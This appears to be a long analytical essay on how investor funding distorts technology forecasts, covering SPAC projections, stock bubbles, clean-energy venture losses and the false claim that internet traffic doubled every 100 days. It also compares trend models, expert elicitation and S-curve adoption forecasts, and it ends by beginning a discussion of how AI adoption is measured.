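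Suppose a start-up forecasts sales of $90 million for next year and raises $60 million on the strength of that forecast. It charges $6 for a product that costs $10 to make and deliver. The $60 million covers the $4 loss on each of 15 million units, which bring in $90 million. The forecast has come true, but nobody has learned how many people would pay $10.

Forecasters need to distinguish three effects of investment money. It influences who publishes forecasts, because people who need investors have a reason to publish high ones. It pays for discounts, which raise demand only while they last. It also pays for real progress, such as a better process or a cheaper factory, which can outlast the funding. Forecasters can't separate the last two effects using sales figures alone, because a 40% price cut will raise sales equally whether the company has cut its costs or is selling at a loss.

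### Who publishes a forecast

Published forecasts can be too optimistic even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose ten founders estimate that they need 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 12 years to launch a product, an average of 7.5 years. If investors fund only those who expect to launch within five years, and only funded companies make the news, the forecasts that readers see will average four years.

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, usually last ten years, investing in the first five and collecting their returns in the rest. Investors are likely to write off a company that hasn't been sold or listed on a stock exchange within three to five years of a major funding round, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). This may help explain why so many founders promise a product "in a few years".

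Some of the best data on promoters' forecasts come from companies that merged with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that sells shares to the public and then looks for a private business to merge with. Companies that list conventionally tend not to publish projections because US law gives them little protection if those prove wrong. SPAC mergers seemed to offer more protection until January 2024, when new rules increased the legal risk (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026)). Both sides also had a reason to make optimistic forecasts, because the SPAC's sponsors needed shareholders to approve the deal and the private company wanted a higher price. Of 142 companies that merged with SPACs between 2010 and 2020, more than 90% gave at least one financial forecast, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Should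 SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (2021).

*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* compares such forecasts with later revenue for mergers from 2004 to 2021. Only 35% of the companies met or beat their projections, whereas an unbiased forecaster would do so about half the time. The share was close to half, at 42%, for forecasts one year ahead. It fell to 21% for forecasts two years ahead, or about 8 of 39 companies, which is very unlikely to be bad luck. The average projection ran four years ahead, so most of the boldest projections were too recent to check.

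Space companies showed the same pattern. Of those that gave investors forecasts in 2021 for a SPAC merger, only Rocket Lab beat its 2022 revenue target, SpaceNews reported. By the following autumn all of them, including Rocket Lab, looked likely to miss their 2023 targets.

High forecasts seem to attract money. Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar found in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* that companies forecasting faster growth had larger share price gains and more trading by private individuals in the five days around the merger announcement. They found little sign that professional investors responded. The companies with the highest forecasts may also have appealed to investors for other reasons, so the study doesn't prove that the forecasts caused the buying.

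### Forecasts as a tool for raising resources

Sociologists of technology were studying this use of forecasts long before SPACs became popular. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) suggest looking "at the future" instead of into it, by studying how people use claims about the future to "marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty". Their main case is transplanting animal organs into people, one of several medical technologies whose reputation swung from revolutionary promise to disappointment. Such promises matter most before a product exists, because supporters have nothing else to show.

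According to Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, an effective promise offers to solve an urgent problem and has the support of some respected specialists. Its promoters also have to beat rival technologies for funds. In the 1980s, for example, molecular biologists who wanted support for genetically modified crops presented ordinary plant breeding as an old technology with little potential left. Promoters also often cite trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as if they were laws of nature, which makes the promised future look inevitable.

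A promise can also come true because people believed it and invested. Many technologies improve with use, as producers gain experience, factories grow and other companies make compatible products. Solar panels improved this way, but KiOR's process for turning wood into fuel did not, even after investors had paid for a full-size plant. So a forecaster should ask whether more money has been improving the product. The sociologists' evidence is mostly case histories and interviews, which explain why promoters' forecasts tend to be too high, but not by how much.

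### When new technologies produce bubbles

Goldfarb and Kirsch wanted to know why some new technologies set off a stock market bubble and others don't. They needed cases of both kinds, so they studied 58 innovations from 1850 to 1970 that earlier researchers had identified as important, whether or not speculation had followed. For radio, one of the 58, they report that shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. They found no speculation around insulin, although it saved many children's lives.

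They identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty about who will profit.** In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, radio sets or transmitters, so investors could find a story to support any of them.
- **"Pure plays".** These are companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology. The public has to be able to buy their shares.
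- **A story that aligns people's beliefs.** After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public.
- **Novice investors.** In the early 1990s investors with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture capital investments. By 2000 they made 40%.

None of these four conditions is necessary for a bubble, and all four together don't guarantee one. Goldfarb and Kirsch also applied the framework to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. This was a fairer test because they had already chosen the conditions. They also discuss technologies for which the framework wrongly predicted a bubble (Goldfarb and Kirsch).

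Goldfarb and Kirsch call any large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust episode", and reserve the word "bubble" for episodes with an influx of novices and an identifiable story. This is a problem because it makes two of their four conditions partly true by definition. Their evidence is more convincing where they compare similar cases.

The best comparison is between Cleveland and London, where companies sold the same electric arc lights. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve of them in 1879. Wealthy local businessmen funded his company and rarely sold their shares. In London, small investors could buy shares on the stock exchange and pay for them two weeks later. Electrical companies there attracted £7 million in the first five months of 1882, and shares in the main Brush company then fell sharply in May. Parliament, under pressure from gas companies, later passed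 a law that slowed the spread of electric light. Well into the 1890s, London still lacked the electric lighting that Paris and New York had.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* defines a bubble more loosely, as any rapid rise and later fall in the share price of the company behind an innovation. It found that bubbles followed 73% of 51 major innovations between 1825 and 2000. The companies usually sold new shares during the bubble, and they raised more money when the bubble was larger. Neither sample gives the odds for an industry such as cultivated meat, because both include only innovations that turned out to be important. But they do show that a crash in share prices is weak evidence that a technology will fail.

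The timing of a crash is also hard to predict. In the model in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2006), investors gradually learn how productive a new technology is. This learning produces price bubbles that investors cannot predict, even though the bubbles are obvious afterwards.

### Clean-energy start-ups after 2006

Venture capital funds put more than $25 billion into clean-energy companies between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. Forecasts of high energy prices encouraged them. US gasoline prices had roughly quadrupled in ten years, and Goldman Sachs predicted that oil would settle at $200 a barrel. In 2007 the venture capitalist John Doerr called green technology "bigger than the Internet". First-round investment rose from $123 million in 16 companies in 2006 to nearly $1 billion in more than 100 companies in 2008, according to Clean Energy Trust. After 2009 only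 about 25 new companies a year received first-round investment.

Gaddy and colleagues compiled results for every clean-energy, software and medical company they could find that raised its first major funding round in those years. More than 90% of the clean-energy companies funded after 2007 failed to return even the money first-round investors had put in. Returns depended heavily on the kind of product a company made.

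| Type of clean-energy company | Returned per dollar invested |
|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | about $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |
| Software | about $3.50 |
| Finance for projects with proven technology | $0.25 |
| Other | $0.20 |

One company could change the result for a whole year. Companies funded in 2010 returned an average of 45% a year to investors, but without Nest, a thermostat maker that Google bought for $3.2 billion, the average would have been −23%.

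Many of the study's inputs are estimates. Gaddy and colleagues assumed that investors broke even when a buyer didn't disclose what it paid for a company, and that they lost everything when a company had gone three years without new funding or a sale. About a fifth of the companies that did repay their investors had gone longer than that, so the study probably wrote off a few too early. Correcting this could hardly turn losses this large into profits.

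The financial crisis, cheap natural gas and a surge in Chinese solar panels all hurt these companies. Gaddy and colleagues think most would have failed anyway, because they needed more money and time than venture funds could give and had to sell in markets where buyers choose the lowest price. Solyndra and Nanosolar, for example, tried to replace silicon panels with panels that used a thin film of other materials. Their backers were right that solar power would grow enormously, but makers of ordinary silicon panels got almost all of the growth.

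Investors' profits are also a poor measure of whether a technology worked. Amyris and KiOR both sold shares to the public before their fuel businesses failed. Early investors could get their money back, so the two companies make biofuels look better in the study than they were.

### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published an estimate from UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Mauch (2010) reproduces the passage in a discussion among network engineers. Odlyzko (2010), a mathematician who had studied internet growth at AT&T, says UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only on their own network.

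*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates how much data the main US networks carried each December. The last column of the table shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
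| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000, the claim would have been too high by a factor of more than 1,000. The estimates are rough because most carriers kept their figures private, but poor data could not explain an error that large.

The claim had been nearly true a little earlier. Traffic grew from 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 two years later, doubling every 112 days. It then went back to doubling roughly every year, but people kept quoting the old rate. Coffman and Odlyzko pointed this out in 1998, two years before the crash, in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*.

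Companies used the claim that internet traffic was doubling every few months to raise money. In late 2000 the head of Level 3 Communications, which sold capacity on fiber-optic cables, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fiber could not keep up. Odlyzko shows in *Internet growth* that anyone could easily have checked this. If traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, each of the world's 500 million users would by then have had to use about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

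Engineers at the large carriers had known for years that the claim was false. When Odlyzko later asked why they hadn't spoken up, some said they hadn't wanted to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders. The carrier Genuity kept quiet because it feared that people would think it was losing customers. At AT&T, managers had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold each year. Odlyzko convinced them that it only doubled. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, which meant the company was gaining market share, but many of the managers seemed disappointed. A story about losing share had helped them get bigger budgets. These accounts, in *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010), are memories from a decade later, but they suggest that silence can bias a public record as much as exaggeration does.

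Even an accurate traffic forecast would have been a bad guide to revenue. In 2000, US mobile phone service carried about 1,500 terabytes a month and brought in $49 billion in revenue. Internet networks carried at least 13 times as much data, but internet connections brought in less than $25 billion.

### The case for overinvestment

Users can benefit from investments that lose money. When telecom companies went bankrupt, their cables stayed in the ground, and new owners could sell capacity at prices too low to have covered the builders' costs. Coffman and Odlyzko wrote in 2001 that demand might catch up with supply within a few years. If there is ten times as much capacity as people need, demand catches up in 3.3 years if traffic doubles every year, or 5.7 years if it grows 50% a year. The glut of Chinese solar panels similarly bankrupted some manufacturers and made solar power cheaper.

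Morck (2021) argues in *Kindleberger Cycles* that companies do too little research because society gains far more from it than the companies that pay for it. A mania that floods a new technology with money may partly correct this. *Two Centuries of Innovations* offers some support, since shares in the innovating companies beat the market between the start and the end of the bubble. But investors had to buy before the rise to earn those returns. People who bought at the peak lost money, though they paid for much of the progress.

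How much remains after a crash depends on what the money bought. Fiber is useful for decades, but the buyer of Range Fuels' ethanol plant got little more than land, and money spent on meal-kit discounts leaves nothing behind. Cheap capacity also doesn't immediately create demand. When the British academic network JANET doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, traffic grew by less than a third, although a press release described the rise in usage as quick.

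A forecast that is too low can also do harm by keeping investment from an industry that would have succeeded. In 1879 one of Alexander Graham Bell's telephone companies offered shares at $100 to pay for expansion and got only $50 for them. Within months it settled a dispute with its main rival, the telegraph company Western Union, and sold its last shares for $600. Bell's company survived investors' doubts, but others may not have. The number of new clean-energy companies fell from 75 in 2007 to 24 in 2013, and nobody can know what the companies that were never started would have achieved.

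Pessimistic forecasts are hard to score. If investors believe that a technology will fail and refuse to fund it, it fails, and the forecast counts as correct. Joly argues that ecological farming methods lost out to genetically modified crops partly in this way, because options that get no early support tend to disappear. Over-optimistic forecasts are easier to score because they usually lead to visible bankruptcies.

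### Signs that sales depend on investors' money

The most direct evidence comes from **sales after discounts end**. A forecaster can compare cities or months with and without a promotion, or wait for a company to cut its marketing. Blue Apron lost customers after it did so in late 2016. The same test works for subsidies, although part of the drop may be temporary if buyers rushed to beat the deadline, as with China's solar farms.

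Repeat purchases give an earlier warning if the forecaster tracks everyone who first bought in a given month, including those who quit. For a subscription business, the rate at which customers leave also limits how large it can become.

If a company's **gross margin** is negative, higher sales use up its funding faster. A margin that rises while prices stay the same is evidence of progress in production. A company with a positive margin can still lose money, as Blue Apron did in 2016.

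A company's cash divided by its monthly cash loss is the number of months it can last without new funding. A company with $120 million that loses $10 million a month has a year. Any three-year sales forecast for it also assumes that it will raise more money or soon stop losing money. If many companies in an industry raised money in the same boom, they are likely to run out at about the same time, so their failures won't be independent.

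**Investing in customers** can make demand look larger than it is. Suppose an equipment maker invests $100 million in a start-up, which spends $80 million of it on the maker's equipment. The maker reports $80 million in sales, but no outside customer has paid anything yet. Loans to customers can have the same effect. In 1998 the equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend the young telecom company Winstar up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's products, and Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. To estimate lasting demand for Lucent's equipment, a forecaster would have needed to know how much Winstar's own customers were paying.

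## Which forecasting methods did best

A forecaster who knows that investors' money inflates a company's sales still needs a way to decide what to predict. Trend models extend past data on costs or sales. Expert elicitation uses structured interviews or surveys to collect specialists' estimates, usually with ranges. Forecasting crowds combine probability estimates from many people who are practised at forecasting but aren't specialists. Forecasters also use engineering cost studies, market-research forecasts and company statements.

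Researchers have compared trend models directly with experts, but only on costs and mostly in energy. The evidence on the other methods comes mainly from separate track records on different questions, so any overall ranking is partly a matter of judgment.

### Trend models of cost

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by using only the data up to some past date to predict what came next. Nagy and colleagues ran one on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. For one past year after another, they fitted six laws to the data up to that year and forecast the later years. They scored errors as ratios, on a logarithmic scale.

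| Law | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Yearly production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and yearly production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Dropped because of large, erratic errors |

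Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, which ignores production, because production had grown exponentially in almost every case. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so a forecaster gains more from finding out how steadily costs have fallen in an industry than from looking for the best equation. Adding a second variable didn't help, probably because a more flexible equation also fits random variation in past data.

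Nagy and colleagues also used data for 1977 to 2009 to forecast future costs. They expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and electricity from large solar plants to cost about two-thirds of that, or 4 cents. IRENA's worldwide average for new solar farms in 2020 was 5.7 cents, so the forecast was about 30% too low, or somewhat less after adjusting for inflation. That is a good result over eleven years. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, but with an expected error of a factor of about five, which is too wide to help much in planning a power grid.

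Trend models need a lot of data. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) say in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* that a learning curve should cover at least three doublings of capacity. Many studies of geothermal power use data that covers only 0.3 of a doubling. Mueller and colleagues collected costs for 206 plants built over seventy years, and found that costs had risen by about 20% with each doubling (90% confidence interval 3% to 41%). Developers had used the best sites first, and what they learned at one site often didn't apply at the next. In the United States, where many plants stand on large, uniform rock formations, costs fell by about 18% per doubling.

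The modeler also has to decide what to count as the same technology. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that this choice can change a projection a lot even if the learning rate stays the same. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time the total capacity built doubles. An industry has built 8 gigawatts of an old design and 1 gigawatt of a new one, and then adds 7 gigawatts of the new design. If the modeler counts only the new design, capacity has doubled three times, from 1 gigawatt to 8, and the cost should fall by 49%. If the modeler counts both designs together, capacity has grown from 9 gigawatts to 16, and the cost should fall by only 17%.

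### Trend models against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert forecasts and trend models on the same questions. They chose six energy technologies for which they had earlier expert estimates and actual 2019 costs. They then used four trend models, which predict costs from either capacity or time, to make forecasts as if from various past years. The longest forecast horizon was ten years.

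The comparison used ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians (their middle estimates) were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, an institute that took part.

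But both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this happened because policy and market forces were changing the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, since the same forces could have made every forecast too high. The comparison also left out products that had disappeared by 2019, because it only included technologies with a measurable cost that year. A sample with more companies like KiOR, which never got its wood-to-fuel process to work, might have made experts look too optimistic instead.

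A long-term trend can mislead modelers as well as experts, as it did with wind power. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that over a recent five-year period, onshore wind costs fell by 35% to 46% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, two to four times the long-term rate. Experts surveyed in 2015 had expected much smaller declines. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that a 2020 survey produced cost estimates for 2050 that were half those from 2015. According to Quartz, one comparison of forecasts from 2014 found that offshore wind costs had fallen faster than any of them predicted.

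One possible reason specialists are too pessimistic about their own field is that they concentrate on barriers they can see and underestimate the combined effect of many small improvements. *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as a hypothesis. It can't hold everywhere, because past forecasts for nuclear power and for bioenergy with carbon capture were too optimistic.

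Overconfidence is better established than pessimism. Meng and colleagues also made forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The 2019 results suggest that the experts didn't know enough to justify narrower ranges. In *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2017) pooled 16 surveys of 169 experts and described overconfidence as a persistent problem. They also warned that the choice of experts and the survey design may bias the results.

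One proposed improvement is to have technical specialists and people who understand policy and adoption revise the estimates in rounds. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. This is probably an improvement, but the reported gain was in the width of the ranges, and a wide range can still miss the actual outcome.

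### Products with little production history

When an industry has produced very little, forecasters have no trend to extend, but they can use engineering cost studies instead. Trancik and colleagues describe how researchers check the models in such studies by comparing the actual change in a product's cost with the sum of the changes that each engineering variable predicts. This tests whether the model explains the past, which is easier than forecasting because the researchers already know how the variables changed.

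Engineering estimates for cultivated meat varied too widely to be useful as forecasts, but they showed what would have to go right. KiOR's investors could have used a similar calculation to see that the company's early test yields were too low to meet the fuel price it had promised.

*Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen, 2024) combines expert judgment with learning curves. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much it needs customizing for each site, rather than estimating what the new product will cost. Each component then gets a range of learning rates from mature technologies with similar ratings. Simple parts that factories can copy get faster rates than complicated parts that engineers have to redesign every time.

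Sievert and colleagues checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to make heat. Mueller and colleagues report that the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. This is encouraging, but the check covered only technologies that reached the market, and a range can overlap with actual costs just because it is wide.

Mueller and colleagues used the ratings to judge two new kinds of geothermal plant. Eleven experts rated existing plants 2.0 for complexity and 2.4 for customization on a scale from 1 to 3. Plants that fracture the rock artificially scored 2.5 for complexity and 2.4 for customization, and those that circulate fluid through sealed wells scored 2.4 and 2.2. Because the new plants are more complex and need about as much customization, Mueller and colleagues doubt that their costs will fall quickly worldwide.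 The IEA's 2024 geothermal report, which relied on direct expert estimates, projected cost reductions of up to 80% by 2035. The plants' actual costs should eventually provide a good test of the two approaches.

### From cost to adoption

Even a perfect cost forecast is not enough to predict how much people will buy. When a product's price halves, its sales might rise by 41% or quadruple, and forecasters can't determine which from a learning curve. Wright's law also needs future production as an input, so using it to predict sales is partly circular.

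Forecasters usually use S-curves to predict adoption, but early sales are a poor guide to where adoption will level off. Suppose two products both start with 0.1% of the population and at first grow by about 50% a year, but one will level off at 10% and the other at 100%. After five years, the first has reached 0.71% and the second 0.75%, a gap too small for an ordinary survey to detect. After fifteen years, they have reached 8% and 30%.

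*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that when a forecaster fits a Bass model to early data, the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have already adopted. The estimated strength of imitation also tends to fall as later data come in. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimates can also drift in the opposite direction, depending on how lopsided the adoption curve is, so a forecaster can't simply apply the same correction every time.

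In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) tested growth curves by comparing forecasts based on data up to 2015 with wind and solar power's actual shares of the world's electricity in 2023.

| Method | Onshore wind in 2023 | Solar in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic S-curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| PROLONG, their own model | 7.8% | 4.8% |
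| Actual share | 7% | 5.3% |

The exponential forecast for solar was too high by a factor of 2.3, and the S-curve forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5. The S-curve placed solar almost at its ceiling, even though solar supplied about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015.

PROLONG did better by using the fact that countries start at different times. Jakhmola and colleagues simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each, then trained a machine-learning model to infer world growth from the countries' early growth. They allowed a country's growth to come in several pulses, since a new subsidy can restart it. The model also did better than simpler curves for gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones. However, Jakhmola and colleagues kept the best-performing version for each technology, so the hindcasts probably overstate its accuracy somewhat.

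PROLONG's forecasts for 2030 will be a stricter test. Its median forecast is that solar will supply 12.3% of electricity, with a middle range of about 11% to 15%. Solar's share rose from 5.3% in 2023 to a little over 8% in 2025. Five more years at that pace would take it to about 15%, the top of the range.

Pooling many local histories also helped in Switzerland. *Probabilistic projections of granular energy technology diffusion at subnational level* (Zielonka, Wen and Trutnevyte, 2023) fitted 12 kinds of S-curve to the spread of solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars in 2,148 municipalities. Forecasts from a single fitted curve tended to level off too low. Combining curves from municipalities with similar histories gave more accurate median forecasts for every kind of curve and every technology. The three most popular curves (logistic, Gompertz and Bass) did worse on average than less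 familiar ones, but no curve was best everywhere. Curves with two growth phases mostly did worse for heat pumps and electric cars, although a similar idea improved the forecasts of Jakhmola and colleagues. The more flexible curves seem to need longer histories than most young industries have.

### Crowds, market researchers and companies

A crowd can answer questions that no data series covers, such as whether a regulator will approve a product by a certain date. It needs precise questions, practice and feedback. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that trained volunteers in a US intelligence tournament were exceptionally well calibrated, and that a practised crowd on the website Metaculus appears to have beaten disease modelers on several COVID-19 questions.

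Neither result shows that crowds can forecast an industry ten years ahead. The crowd in the Good Judgment challenge on vehicles was at first too optimistic about self-driving cars, and the Rethink Priorities panel's earliest forecasts are for 2031, so they can't be checked yet. Still, a crowd with nothing to sell avoids the most obvious problem with company forecasts, and it can revise its probabilities as soon as news arrives.

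Market-research firms base their forecasts on an estimate of current sales and a growth rate, and either can be badly wrong. Commercial forecasts were roughly right for meal kits, far too high for plant-based meat and often far too low for solar power, so a reader can't correct them by lowering them all by the same percentage.

Company statements are more consistently too optimistic, as SPAC projections and launch dates for self-driving cars showed. A company knows its own plans better than outsiders do, so its launch date is useful as the earliest plausible date, but it is a poor central estimate.

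### One framework in four industries

Comparing methods across industries is hard because each industry usually has different forecasters. The forecasts of Tony Seba, an American entrepreneur, are close to an experiment because he applied one framework to several industries. He used it for energy and transport in his 2014 book *Clean Disruption of Energy and Transportation*. RethinkX, the think tank he founded with the investor James Arbib, then extended it to food.

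The framework extends the cost curves of several technologies, such as batteries, sensors and computing, to estimate the year in which they will combine into a product much cheaper than the existing one. It assumes that adoption then follows a steep S-curve, with most of the market switching in ten to fifteen years. As the old industry loses customers, its unit costs rise, which speeds up the switch.

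| Source | Claim | Due | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seba, 2014 | Batteries cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour | about 2023 | $139 in 2023 and $108 in 2025 |
| Seba, 2014 | All new energy comes from solar or wind | 2030 | Nearly nine-tenths of new power capacity in 2024 |
| Seba, 2014 | Solar could supply all the world's energy if it kept growing by about 43% a year | 2030 | A little over 8% of electricity in 2025 |
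| Seba, 2014 | All new mass-market vehicles are electric | 2030 | About a quarter of new cars in 2025, counting plug-in hybrids |
| RethinkX, 2017 | A robotaxi mile costs at most a quarter as much as a mile in a new car | 2021 | Waymo charged about as much as Uber |
| RethinkX, 2017 | Robotaxis provide 95% of US passenger miles | 2030 | About 0.04% of miles driven in California in mid-2026 |
| RethinkX, 2019 | The number of US cattle falls by half | 2030 | Down about 9% from 2019 to 2026 |

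The battery prices come from BloombergNEF's yearly surveys, the share of new power capacity from IRENA, and the cattle numbers from the US Department of Agriculture.

Seba's battery forecast was very good. The 2023 price was about $108 in 2014 dollars. Seba was also right about the direction of solar power when official projections were flat, but overestimated the amount. Growth of 43% a year from the end of 2013 would have led to about 10,200 gigawatts by the end of 2025, 3.7 times the actual capacity. That error is still much smaller than the one in the IEA's 2010 projection.

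The transport forecast has done far worse. RethinkX counted its ten years from regulatory approval, which it expected in 2021. California first let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours in August 2023, so a generous scorer could move the deadline to 2033. But even if Waymo's share of California's miles grew by 50% every year, it would take 19 years to reach 95%.

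The food forecast looks equally unlikely. Demand for cattle products shows no sign of the 70% fall that RethinkX predicted, since Americans eat about as much beef per person as they did in 2019. The herd shrank mostly because of drought and high costs for ranchers, and beef prices rose to record levels, whereas falling demand would have pushed them down.

One likely reason for the difference is that batteries and solar panels are mass-produced and had long records of falling costs. Robotaxis had no such record. Sensors and computing had become cheaper, but the framework didn't account for enough of the work of running a fleet and entering each new city. The new foods also had little history of large-scale production to extrapolate from.

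Buyers' behavior matters too. Electricity from a solar panel works like any other electricity, so a lower price is often enough to make a sale. An electric car has to suit its driver's trips and access to charging, and most people don't replace their cars every year. A food company has to win the customer again at every meal. So the framework did best on cost, less well on the spread of electric cars, and worst where both cost and buyers' behavior were guesses.

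This comparison is not a clean test of the methods, because the framework nearly always predicts fast disruption and so was bound to look better in the industries that grew fastest. A forecaster who predicted flat lines like the IEA's for every industry would have been wrong about solar but about right on American beef.

### When investment surges or stops

None of these hindcasts compares the methods before and after a swing in investor funding, so we can only infer how each would perform. Nagy and colleagues say that yearly production rarely fell much in their data, and that they had too few cases of irregular growth to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's. The SPAC study covers a boom but evaluates only company projections, not other methods.

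Forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law differ most when investment stops. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which has been happening every two years. If investors leave and the next doubling takes ten years, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by 20% over the decade. Moore's law still predicts a 67% fall, because it depends only on time. Wright's law seems safer, but only if the forecaster also predicts the fall in production.

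Space launches are a historical case, although governments paid for them. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, estimate that the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 by the early 1970s. After the Apollo program ended, costs rose slightly and then stayed about level until the early 1990s. Assuming the cost reached $20,000 in 1972, extending the earlier trend would have given a forecast of about $2,200 for 1990, too low by a factor of nine. Wright's law would also have given too low a forecast, since countries kept launching rockets without making them cheaper.

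The recent boom led to the opposite error. Terzi and Nicoli fitted Wright's law to launches up to 2015 and forecast costs to 2025. Their best forecast assumed that payloads would keep growing at their 30-year rate, and actual costs stayed within its margin of error until 2023. They conclude that the method tends to underestimate price falls. Yearly payloads grew by 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and by 31% a year after 2020, and no model fitted to the earlier period could have predicted that change.

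They also found that costs within a family of rockets fell by only about 6% per doubling, compared with 21% for the industry. Over the past three decades, more of the decline came from customers moving to cheaper rockets than from improvements to existing ones. An industry trend like this depends on continued funding for new designs, so a funding crash could end it even if existing companies kept learning.

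More money doesn't always lower costs. Subsidies set off a geothermal boom in Türkiye in the 2010s, but Mueller and colleagues found that costs there stayed roughly stable as capacity grew. Construction collapsed after the government phased out the subsidies. A forecast from an adoption curve fitted during the boom would have been far too high, and one from a curve fitted just after the boom could miss a later recovery if subsidies returned.

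Engineering studies usually assume that someone will finance the factory. If a plant costs $300 million and makes 25 million units a year, investors who want 10% a year need $1.20 from each unit, and those who want 20% need $2.40. A careful study can show this effect but can't predict which investors will finance the plant.

Experts and crowds can account for a funding collapse immediately, which is their main advantage over a fitted curve, but they can also become too optimistic in a boom. Asking them for two forecasts, one with continued funding and one without, would at least show how much of their optimism depends on that funding. Market-research forecasts that extend recent sales will count subsidized demand as normal demand. Company statements are likely to be least reliable in a boom.

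The ranking below is a judgment based on these tests and track records. "None" means that no test or track record compares the methods directly on that question.

| Question and stage | Methods, best first | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost, with ten or more years of data | Trend model; experts; company statement | Trend models beat experts on six energy technologies; company statements not compared |
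| Unit cost, with little production | Ratings matched to learning rates; engineering study; company statement | None; ratings checked alone on three technologies |
| Date of first sale | Crowd; independent experts; company statement | None |
| Sales in the next year or two | Recent trend without promotions; crowd; market research; company statement | None |
| Adoption in about ten years, during early growth | Model pooling many places; crowd; single S-curve; market research | Only between growth curves, mostly in energy |
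| Final ceiling, before growth slows | Wide range based on similar products; single S-curve | None; single fits often put the ceiling too low |
| Any of these, when investment surges or stops | Separate forecasts with and without funding; Wright's law for cost; market research; company statement | None |

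## AI adoption: what is measured and how forecasts have done

Every method in that ranking starts from figures for current use. Surveys at the end of 2025 put AI adoption in the United States anywhere from 18% to 78%, depending on whom researchers asked and what they counted. A forecast that half of companies will use AI by a certain year could therefore have already come true by one measure but still be years away by another.

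### Why the figures differ

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers about generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, which produce text or images. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asks senior executives about their companies and gives more weight to companies with more employees.

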